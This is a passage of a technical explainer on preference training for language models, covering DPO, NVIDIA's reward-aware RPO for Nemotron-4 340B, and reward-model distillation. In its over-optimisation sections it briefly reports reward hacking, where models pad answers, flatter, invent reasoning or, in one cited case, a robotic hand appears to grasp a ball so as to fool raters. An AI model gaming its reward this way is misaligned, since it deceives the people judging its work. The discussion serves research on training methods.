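# Reward-aware preference optimisation and reward-distance penalties

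## How preference training works and how it goes too far

Preference optimisation is a stage in training a large language model, after the model has learnt to predict text and imitate example answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen one and less likely to write responses like the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which partly explains their popularity.

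A comparison records which of two responses a labeller preferred, but not by how much. Two nearly identical answers therefore get the same kind of label as a good answer and a dangerous one, and common training methods keep pushing the two responses apart in both cases. Reward-aware methods add a score for how much better the preferred response is, while reward-distance penalties penalise the model for going above or below a target.

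### From comparisons to a score

The policy is the language model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training.

To turn wins and losses into numbers, most methods borrow a model of contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r, and the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

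P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 5 to 99.3%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

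People's preferences need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. A's score must then lead B's by 1, and B's must lead C's by 1, so A must lead C by 2 and win 88% of the time. If people prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no set of scores fits, even though everyone would agree on the order A, B, C. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this misfit by adding up the leads around triangles of responses (A over B, B over C, C over A), a sum that is always zero for Bradley-Terry scores. They prove that a larger network can remove the rest of the approximation error but not this part.

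The usual next step is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that estimates the response's intrinsic quality. Developers train it by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

Then comes the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training seeks the policy that maximises

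average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produced. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

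### How DPO removes the reward model

RLHF takes a lot of compute because the policy has to generate text throughout training and several networks have to run at once. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses algebra to derive another way of optimizing the same objective.

The first step finds the best policy for a known reward. Define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

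πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x).

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The RLHF objective for a prompt then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ πᵣ). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is πᵣ itself. For example, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.995% of the time with β = 0.1.

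Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. The second step turns the formula round, so that the policy determines the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which scores a response by how much more or less probable it is under the policy than under the reference model. The log Z(x) term depends only on the prompt. It cancels because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores.

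What remains is the implicit gap, the implicit reward of the chosen response y⁺ minus that of the rejected response y⁻:

implicit gap = β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)).

Replacing the reward model's difference with this gap gives the DPO loss, −log σ(implicit gap). Training needs only the stored comparisons and the probabilities that two models assign to them. In the original tests, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

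### One pair, two very different losers

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the chosen response is a clear sentence naming Canberra. The rejected response also names Canberra but is a little clumsy in one version of the dataset, and names Sydney in another. The DPO loss is the same function of the implicit gap in both versions. The table uses β = 0.1, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried. Its third column gives the weight that multiplies the training update, and its last column gives the factor by which the policy has raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

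| Implicit gap | DPO loss | Weight on the update | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 7.4 times |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 485 million times |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | about 10⁴³ times |

A gap of 0.2 might be about right for the clumsy sentence, since it corresponds to a reader who prefers the smoother version 55% of the time. But the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets, whether it reaches 2 or 10.

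The update shrinks as the gap grows. At a gap of 2 it has under a quarter of its starting weight, and at 10 it has practically none, so the gap stays finite in any real training run. But the learning rate and the number of passes over the data determine where it stops, and neither has anything to do with how bad the rejected response was.

The KL term is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, but it fails to do so when one response in a pair always wins. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. The Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce a 100% win rate only with an infinite reward gap, and the best policy then gives the losing response zero probability whatever the KL coefficient. Small samples can make preferences look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people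 prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and a dataset with one label per pair is always unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF can be more robust in practice because its separately trained reward model underfits. The reward model never reaches the infinite scores that one-sided labels call for, and its finite scores keep the KL penalty effective. DPO loses this accidental protection by dropping the reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the DPO loss with a squared loss that aims for an implicit reward gap of one half on every pair. This stops the gap from growing without limit, but the target is the same whether the worse answer has a clumsy sentence or names the wrong city.

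The gap can also grow while both responses become less likely, as Wills and colleagues point out. If each starts at 1% and training lowers the chosen response to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.05%, the implicit gap rises to 0.23 and the loss falls. But 1.45 percentage points of probability have gone to other responses, which no labeller may ever have seen. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this problem to the labels. The model should imitate both responses if both are good and avoid both if both are poor, but a preference alone doesn't show which case applies. Viano, Zhou and colleagues also cite several earlier results in which DPO-style training drifts towards responses outside the data.

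### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation is continued training that raises the measured objective while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padded answers, flattering agreement and made-up reasoning among the forms it takes in language models.

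The standard picture of overoptimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true score for every response, and human labels cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called a gold judge. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses that the gold judge had labelled. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

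The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, reached a peak and came down. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

d × (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, and d × (a − b d) for best-of-n.

The constant a determines the early gain and b the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

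Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the policy producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to score length highly, even well past the point where extra words help. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, the gold score still rises whenever the proxy does, only more slowly.

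Their result on the KL penalty is less favourable to the standard objective. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not produce a better policy at the same distance. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

The same rise and fall has since appeared in newer kinds of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies policies whose reward comes from a rubric, a checklist that a grader applies to each answer. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. The pattern also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning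 formula also fits win rates for DPO and related methods.

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce a hump, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that overrates every response by the same constant. It ranks responses exactly as the true reward does, so picking the best of n with it does no systematic harm. Errors are harmful when they favour some responses over others, in a direction that training can find.

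### What more data does to the peak

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rule for how large a KL budget the data can support. The budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The argument treats training as a search for the best item in a large pool. Let the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The best of n random draws then sits roughly s√(2 log n) above the average. A KL budget of K lets a policy do about as well as someone who picks the best of e^K draws, which caps the gain at s√(2K). The data impose a cap of their own. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about all the others the policy knows nothing. Together the caps give

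gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of responses that suit any one prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct policies that achieve a gain of this order, so the bound is not merely cautious. A budget that grows more slowly than log M wastes data, and one that grows faster invites over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy's peak was the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach with any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern held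 when noise flipped a third of the labels.

The evidence is therefore strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for the exact square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the same test and did slightly better than the square-root form with noisy labels. With clean labels, the two forms differed clearly only for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, and they leave policy training and human labels to future work.

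Even so, the result means that the peak in the older curve is specific to a particular reward model and the amount of data behind it, so a KL budget that is safe for one project may be too large or too small for another. In Aouad and colleagues' idealised setting, a proxy that made perfect use of its comparisons would never push the gold reward down, though extra budget would eventually stop helping. The gold reward declines only if the proxy is wrong about responses the policy can reach.

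### Three distances, none of them from quality

Developers have tried to keep three different quantities small so that further preference training doesn't make the model worse. The three are easy to confuse because keeping any of them small can be described as "not going too far".

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It involves no reward at all.

Reward-aware training reduces the distance between the implicit gap and a target gap. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, set the target at η × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where the scores come from a reward model and the developer picks the scale η. Suppose η is 1 and the reward model scores the clumsy Canberra sentence 0.2 below the good one and the Sydney answer 10 below the good one. The target gaps are then 0.2 and 10, so if both pairs have an implicit gap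 of 2, a squared penalty narrows the gap for the clumsy pair and widens it for the Sydney pair. Sun and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which the target gap is infinite for every pair.

In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) use a reward model to score whole responses. They train the policy to minimise the squared difference between its response's score and the score of a human-written response to the same prompt. If the human response scores 3, an output that scores 5 is penalised as much as one that scores 1. They object that KL penalties restrain the policy but leave the reward objective unchanged.

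A small value of one of these distances does not guarantee a small value of another. A policy can create a very large implicit gap by making an already improbable response far less probable, but this barely changes the KL divergence, which averages over the text the policy actually generates. Conversely, the KL divergence can be large when the gap is exactly on target, because both responses can lose probability to other text. A policy can also match the human score on every prompt with text very different from both the human's and the reference model's.

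None of the formulas includes a term for intrinsic quality. KL measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, regardless of direction, and a policy that stays close to a mediocre reference model remains mediocre. Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour substantially even under a tight KL limit.

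The other two distances use targets from a reward model, so its errors affect them. A constant error is harmless here too, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but an error that varies between responses does not. If the reward model overrates length, for example, the target gap is too wide for every pair in which the longer answer won, and a policy that matches its targets exactly learns the full bias. Matching the score of a human demonstration limits how far the policy can exploit such a bias, but a long, wrong answer may score the same as a short, correct one.

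Viano and colleagues define a useful quantity, the average squared difference between the rating gap in the data and the gap in the annotator's own hidden reward. Researchers can compute it only in synthetic experiments, where the hidden reward is known. It also averages only over the kind of response in the dataset, so it can be small even if the difference is large for responses that the policy later learns to write.

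Even the annotator's hidden reward is an imperfect measure of quality. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their study, since a gold judge can reveal mismatches between a proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people wanted. They give the example of a robotic hand that learnt from human feedback to look as though it had grasped a ball when seen from the raters' viewpoint.

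## Nemotron-4 340B: the first reward-aware loss

NVIDIA introduced Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) in 2024 while training Nemotron-4 340B, an openly released language model with 340 billion parameters. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), language models generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training, and a reward model ranked most of the preference pairs. NVIDIA therefore already had scores for most of its responses, but DPO used them only to decide which response won.

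### Problems with DPO

NVIDIA first trained the model with DPO and ran into several problems. The implicit reward gap between chosen and rejected responses grew as it should, but the probabilities of both fell, even when the chosen response was good. Long runs overfitted. A gain on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench (where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations), usually came with a loss on another, such as MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge). Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, so the model was "unlearning" good answers.

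Falling probabilities are a common problem with DPO, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. In the paper's experiments, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The paper traces this to pairs whose two responses have similar representations inside the model, and filtering out those pairs largely fixed the problem.

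NVIDIA first tried to patch DPO by adding a supervised loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, and by keeping only pairs whose chosen response was high quality. The supervised loss mattered more than usual because other models had written the responses, so the policy could easily drift away from them. But even with both changes, the loss still didn't account for how much worse the rejected response was.

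### The loss and its gradient

Call the implicit gap a and the target gap b, where b = η × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The Bradley-Terry formula turns each gap into a probability that the chosen response wins: σ(a) according to the policy and σ(b) according to the reward model. RPO minimises the KL divergence between the two:

D(a‖b) = σ(b) log[σ(b) / σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log[(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))].

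This is a Bernoulli KL divergence, which compares two distributions with two outcomes each, a win or a loss for the chosen response. It is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. It is separate from the KL penalty in RLHF.

The derivative with respect to a shows what training does to the gap. Only −σ(b) log σ(a) and −(1 − σ(b)) log(1 − σ(a)) depend on a. The derivative of log σ(a) is 1 − σ(a), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(a)) is −σ(a), so

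dD/da = −σ(b)(1 − σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b))σ(a) = σ(a) − σ(b).

Training moves against the gradient, so the push on the gap is σ(b) − σ(a), which widens the gap when positive and narrows it when negative. For DPO the push is 1 − σ(a), which is always positive. The table compares the two pushes for the clumsy Canberra sentence, which has a target of 0.2, and for a clearly worse answer, which has a target of 4.

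| Implicit gap | RPO, target 0.2 | RPO, target 4 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.43 | +0.45 |
| 2 | −0.33 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| 4 | −0.43 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 6 | −0.45 | −0.02 | +0.002 |

At the start, RPO pushes the close pair apart with a tenth of DPO's force and treats the clear pair almost exactly as DPO does. If the close pair's gap reaches 2, perhaps because of what the policy learnt from other pairs, DPO keeps widening it, while RPO narrows it. RPO does this by making the rejected response more likely relative to the chosen one, which counteracts the unlearning of a good rejected answer.

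The correction is much weaker for clear pairs. Since σ(a) cannot exceed 1, the inward pull is at most 1 − σ(b), which is 0.018 for a target of 4. An implicit gap of 6 or even 60 on such a pair is therefore barely corrected, whereas with a squared distance the pull would grow in proportion to the overshoot. Because RPO limits the gap firmly only for near-ties, it differs from DPO mainly in how it treats them.

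The formula also doesn't stop both responses from becoming less likely, since it depends only on the gap between them. RPO may indirectly reduce this drop in likelihood by pushing them apart less strongly, but NVIDIA still kept a supervised loss on the chosen responses.

### How large is a target gap?

Whether RPO differs much from DPO in practice depends on the size of b, and therefore on the units of the reward model. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA built the reward model it used for Nemotron. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final dataset had 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and the reward model learnt to predict the five ratings by minimising squared error.

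The Nemotron-4 340B reward model produces gaps in rating points, but σ takes log-odds, which a Bradley-Terry reward model would have produced directly. The coefficient η converts rating points to log-odds, and NVIDIA fixed it at 1.

NVIDIA recommends combining the five ratings into a single score with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. With these weights, a response that is one point more helpful and one point more correct scores 1.04 higher, which at η = 1 gives it a 74% chance of being preferred. A four-point lead on helpfulness, correctness and coherence gives a gap of 6 and a 99.8% chance. These probabilities rest on the assumption that η should be 1. People might actually prefer the better response in the first example 90% of the time, in which case the target is too small and RPO holds the policy back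 from a real improvement.

In later experiments, Sun and colleagues tuned η between 1 and 100 for the offline version of this loss. At η = 100, even a rating difference of 0.2 gives a target of 20, and σ(20) is so close to 1 that RPO is practically the same as DPO.

The coefficient β matters as much, because it sets how far the odds must move to reach the target. For a target of 1, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must rise by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the reference model. NVIDIA searched values of β from 0.001 to 1. At β = 1 the odds must rise by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.001 the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, and training may well end before the odds rise that far. In that case the loss never pulls the gap back down to the target, and RPO works only as a gentler DPO that gives less weight to pairs with similar rewards.

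### DPO and its relatives as choices of target

NVIDIA noted in 2024 that its loss was related to several existing ones, and Sun and colleagues later worked out the connections. In DPO the target b is infinite, so σ(b) is 1, the second term of the divergence is zero, and the first becomes −log σ(a), which is the DPO loss. Other methods use a finite target that doesn't depend on any score.

| Method | Target gap | Distance | Same target for every pair? |
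|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | Bernoulli KL | yes |
| DPO with soft labels | log(c / (1 − c)) | Bernoulli KL | yes |
| IPO | a constant | squared | yes |
| RPO | η × score difference | Bernoulli KL | no |

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is the squared loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. Soft labels come from conservative DPO, a 2023 variant by Eric Mitchell for noisy data. It assigns a confidence c to the chosen response being better, rather than treating this as certain. A confidence of 90% gives a target gap of 2.2, and 80% gives 1.4.

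Comparing the methods this way separates two ideas that RPO combines, a finite target and a target that varies with quality. An experiment that compares only RPO and DPO can't show which idea helped.

RPO was not quite the first loss of its kind. Sun and colleagues also prove that, with β and η both equal to 1, it is the same as the loss in BRAIn, which Pandey and colleagues published earlier in 2024. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) had also objected that DPO treats slight and strong preferences alike, but their offset sets only a minimum for the gap. NVIDIA added a general form with an adjustable scale and tested it on a very large model.

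### The Nemotron training run

NVIDIA first fine-tuned the model in two supervised rounds, one on about 800,000 coding examples and one on 200,000 examples of many kinds. It then ran DPO for one pass over 160,000 preference pairs, adding the supervised loss at a weight between 0.00001 and 0.001.

The DPO model became both the starting point and the reference model for RPO. NVIDIA used 300,000 pairs, filtered the chosen responses less strictly than for DPO and set the weight of the supervised loss to 0.00001. It ran three rounds of RPO, using the model from each round as the starting point and reference model for the next.

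| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (%) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions (%) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

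Every score was higher after three rounds of RPO than after DPO. NVIDIA describes the improvement as uniform, which is true overall but not of each round, since HumanEval fell in the second round and MT-Bench in the third. Neither fall means much, because HumanEval has 164 problems, so its 2.4-point drop is four problems, and Sun and colleagues later found that MT-Bench fluctuated so much during training that it hardly showed any learning.

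Because the reference model is reset each round, the implicit gap starts again at zero, and the target limits how far the policy moves in that round but not in total. If every round fitted its targets exactly for all responses, three rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by three. The reset also excludes any gap created by DPO, so if DPO had already pushed two similar responses too far apart, RPO would push them slightly further.

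### Did RPO prevent overfitting?

NVIDIA says that learning the reward gap "prevents the overfitting issue". The gradient makes this plausible for close pairs. The table of results is weaker evidence, because the loss wasn't the only change between the DPO and RPO stages. The RPO stage also used nearly twice as many pairs, a looser filter, a different range of β and three rounds of training instead of one. NVIDIA didn't report a DPO run with the same data and number of rounds. This matters because Sun and colleagues later found that repeated rounds of DPO also kept improving a smaller model.

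The supervised loss also makes the results harder to interpret. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), whose method is also called RPO, argues that such a loss limits over-optimisation by itself. Its method beat plain DPO in 58% of comparisons on MT-Bench, but in only about 52% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses a model as judge. A stronger supervised loss can't explain NVIDIA's gains, because NVIDIA's RPO stage used the lowest weight in the range tried for DPO. But both stages included a supervised loss, so the results don't show what NVIDIA's RPO does without one.

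The biggest gain in the table, 16.5 points on IFEval in the first round, may be due to the training data rather than the loss. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. NVIDIA built some of its preference prompts from IFEval's instruction templates, checked the responses with a Python program, and paired a passing response as the preferred one with a failing response as the rejected one. If the RPO data contained more of these pairs than the DPO data, practice on the same kind of task could account for much of the gain. GSM8K has a milder version of this problem, because NVIDIA also took preference prompts from the GSM8K training set and checked the responses against the known answers.

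For these checked pairs, the reward-aware target could even do harm. The program determines which response wins, but the formula still takes the size of the gap from the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores a well-written answer with four paragraphs above a plainer one with the required three. Taken literally, the formula gives a negative target and trains the policy towards the answer that failed the check.

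The best evidence for NVIDIA's claim is that MT-Bench rose by 0.3 during RPO while MMLU held steady, without the trade-off NVIDIA had complained of. But the DPO stage in the same table doesn't show that trade-off either, as MMLU rose by 0.1 and MT-Bench fell by 0.09. The overfitting that motivated RPO must have happened in other runs, probably longer ones, and there are no RPO runs of the same length to compare them with.

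NVIDIA also had no gold judge to track true quality during training, so it could have missed a curve like that of Gao and colleagues. It did ask people to compare the final model with GPT-4-1106-preview on 136 prompts. The Nemotron model won 28% of the comparisons, tied 47% and lost 25%. This is a good result for the model, but it gives little evidence about the loss function, since nobody rated the DPO checkpoint in the same way.

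### A matched comparison

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) came closer to a fair test in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*. Their method, MMPO, sets the target probability to σ(γ × rating difference) and trains with cross-entropy. This differs from RPO's loss only by a term that doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradients are the same, with γ in place of η. They trained Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters with MMPO and with DPO, from the same starting points and on the same data. The datasets were UltraFeedback, which had ratings from GPT-4, and SHP, which had votes from Reddit users.

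The clearest sign of overfitting came from the 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. During the first two passes over the data, the implicit gap on held-out pairs grew gradually under both methods. In the third pass, DPO's gap rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's gap stayed moderate and its score rose. This is the pattern NVIDIA described. However, MMPO's score dropped in the first pass, which Kim and colleagues attributed to underfitting.

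MMPO's final score was 7.53 and DPO's was 7.40. Kim and colleagues also tried methods that use the same finite target for every pair, and these did worse than DPO. Soft labels scored 7.12 at both 90% and 80% confidence, and IPO scored 6.50. So a finite target alone was not enough to improve on DPO, and the information about quality seems to have mattered. The soft labels are the cleaner comparison because IPO also uses a different distance.

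These differences need some caution. When Kim and colleagues removed only the tied pairs from UltraFeedback, 6% of the data, DPO's score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. DPO can't learn anything sensible from ties, so losing them probably didn't cause a drop that large. More likely, scores move by several tenths for reasons unrelated to the loss, and MMPO's lead of 0.13 could easily be noise.

The result on the Reddit data is harder to dismiss. DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. But DPO reached 7.08 when Kim and colleagues dropped every pair whose scores differed by five or less, which recovers about four-fifths of MMPO's advantage without any target gaps. This fits what the gradient suggests, that RPO helps mainly by pushing close pairs apart less, since their labels are also the most likely to be wrong.

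Kim and colleagues relied on GPT-4's grades, so their experiment had no gold judge either. Sun and colleagues had one when they returned to RPO in 2025, and found that offline RPO and DPO performed about equally well when both were well tuned.

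## Reward model distillation: matching the policy to explicit scores

RPO compares win probabilities, which level off near 1, so it corrects the policy only weakly when the reward gap on a clear pair has grown too large. In May 2024, a month before the Nemotron report, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues at Google posted *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, which compares the gaps themselves and penalises the squared difference. They call this distillation, the usual word for training one model to reproduce another's outputs, because the policy's implicit rewards have to reproduce the scores of an explicit reward model. The journal version appeared in 2025.

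### The degenerate optima of DPO

The argument for a target begins with a proof about DPO. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately, so the gap on one pair can change without affecting any other. Since −log σ(gap) approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity, every gap is infinite at the optimum. The rejected responses then have zero probability, while the chosen responses can have any probability above zero.

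This allows bad policies to reach a low DPO loss. For example, a policy could give each chosen response a probability of one in a trillion and each rejected response a probability of zero, and put the remaining probability on text that no labeller saw. Its loss would be as low as that of a policy that produces only the chosen responses.

Changing β doesn't prevent the degenerate solution, because the loss is above zero at any finite gap. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β affects only how fast training approaches that solution. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already shown that one-sided labels lead to infinite gaps. Fisch and colleagues add that the probabilities of the preferred responses can go to zero along with those of the rejected ones.

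The assumptions are more realistic than they look, since most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters. But a real language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so it can't set each response's probability separately. Even if a loss has bad optima, training may not move towards them.

### Where the probability goes

Fisch and colleagues examine where training actually leads by following gradient descent in a bag-of-words model, which gives every word a weight and ignores word order. All weights start equal. When the two responses have the same length, each DPO step raises the weights of words that occur more often in the chosen response, lowers those of words that occur more often in the rejected one, and leaves the rest unchanged.

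In this example, the chosen response is "the capital is Canberra", the rejected one is "the capital is Sydney", and the vocabulary contains only the five words in these sentences. Training increases the weight of "Canberra" and decreases the weight of "Sydney", leaving the other three unchanged. The table shows the probabilities as training raises the odds of the chosen sentence over the rejected one.

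| Odds, chosen over rejected | Chosen sentence | Rejected sentence | "Canberra" four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2.7 | 0.22% | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| 55 | 0.06% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0000002% | 81% |

The chosen sentence gains a little probability at first, but then nearly all the probability goes to a string that repeats the one word distinguishing the chosen sentence. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward gap in the last row is only 0.8. At that point the DPO update still has over 60% of its starting weight, so training would continue in the same direction.

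Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the bag-of-words model, the probability of the string that repeats the most distinctive word never falls relative to that of the chosen response, and an upper limit on the chosen response's probability never rises. The chosen response's probability falls fastest when the two responses differ in only a few words. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because by the time the policy has learnt from pairs with very different responses, it may have already lowered the probability of the chosen responses in similar pairs. A real language model takes word order into account and need not start repeating "Canberra". But in experiments on full-size models, *Unintentional Unalignment* also traced falling probabilities to pairs with similar responses.

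### The squared loss

For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the distillation loss is

[r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β (log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)))]².

This is the squared difference between the target gap and the implicit gap, with the scale η equal to 1. IPO has the same squared form, but with a constant target.

Suppose the reward model scores one response 2 points above the other and β is 0.1. The implicit gap is 0.1 times the difference between the two log-probability ratios, so that difference has to reach 20 to match the scores. This multiplies the odds of the higher-scored response over the other by about 485 million, but the change is spread over whole responses. If each response has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), an average difference of 0.2 per token is enough.

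The distillation loss is zero when the policy's implicit reward gap equals the target. If the gap overshoots, the pull back towards the target is proportional to the overshoot. With a target of 4, the pull is 28 times as strong at a gap of 60 as at a gap of 6.

However, pairs with large score differences dominate training. A pair with a target of 10 starts with a loss of 100, while one with a target of 0.2 starts with a loss of 0.04. A few pairs with extreme scores, which may be wrong, can outweigh thousands of pairs with close scores. In a 2026 comparison, Viano and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of the usual value to get good results from distillation. Distillation still trailed their best method, which used both preferences and ratings.

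Score differences also avoid conflicts that a constant target can create. Suppose labellers prefer A to B and B to C. IPO sets a target of one unit for both gaps, so A ends up two units ahead of C. If a labeller then confirms that A beats C, IPO sets a target of one unit for that pair too, and the best compromise shrinks A's lead over C to four-thirds of a unit, even though the new label favours A. Targets based on scores can't conflict in this way, because A's lead over C always equals its lead over B plus B's lead over C.

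Distillation needs no preference labels once the reward model exists. It can use any pair of responses, and developers can score all the responses before training starts, which is much faster than having the policy generate text throughout training. The reward model can also be a different size from the policy.

A reward model can help even when it is trained on the same comparisons that DPO would use, because developers can limit overfitting by regularising it or stopping its training early. Distillation thus deliberately restores a protection that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues thought RLHF happened to have.

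### What matching every gap would achieve

Distillation removes the infinite gaps between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Like RPO, however, it constrains only the gap, so on a single pair it doesn't keep the chosen response likely.

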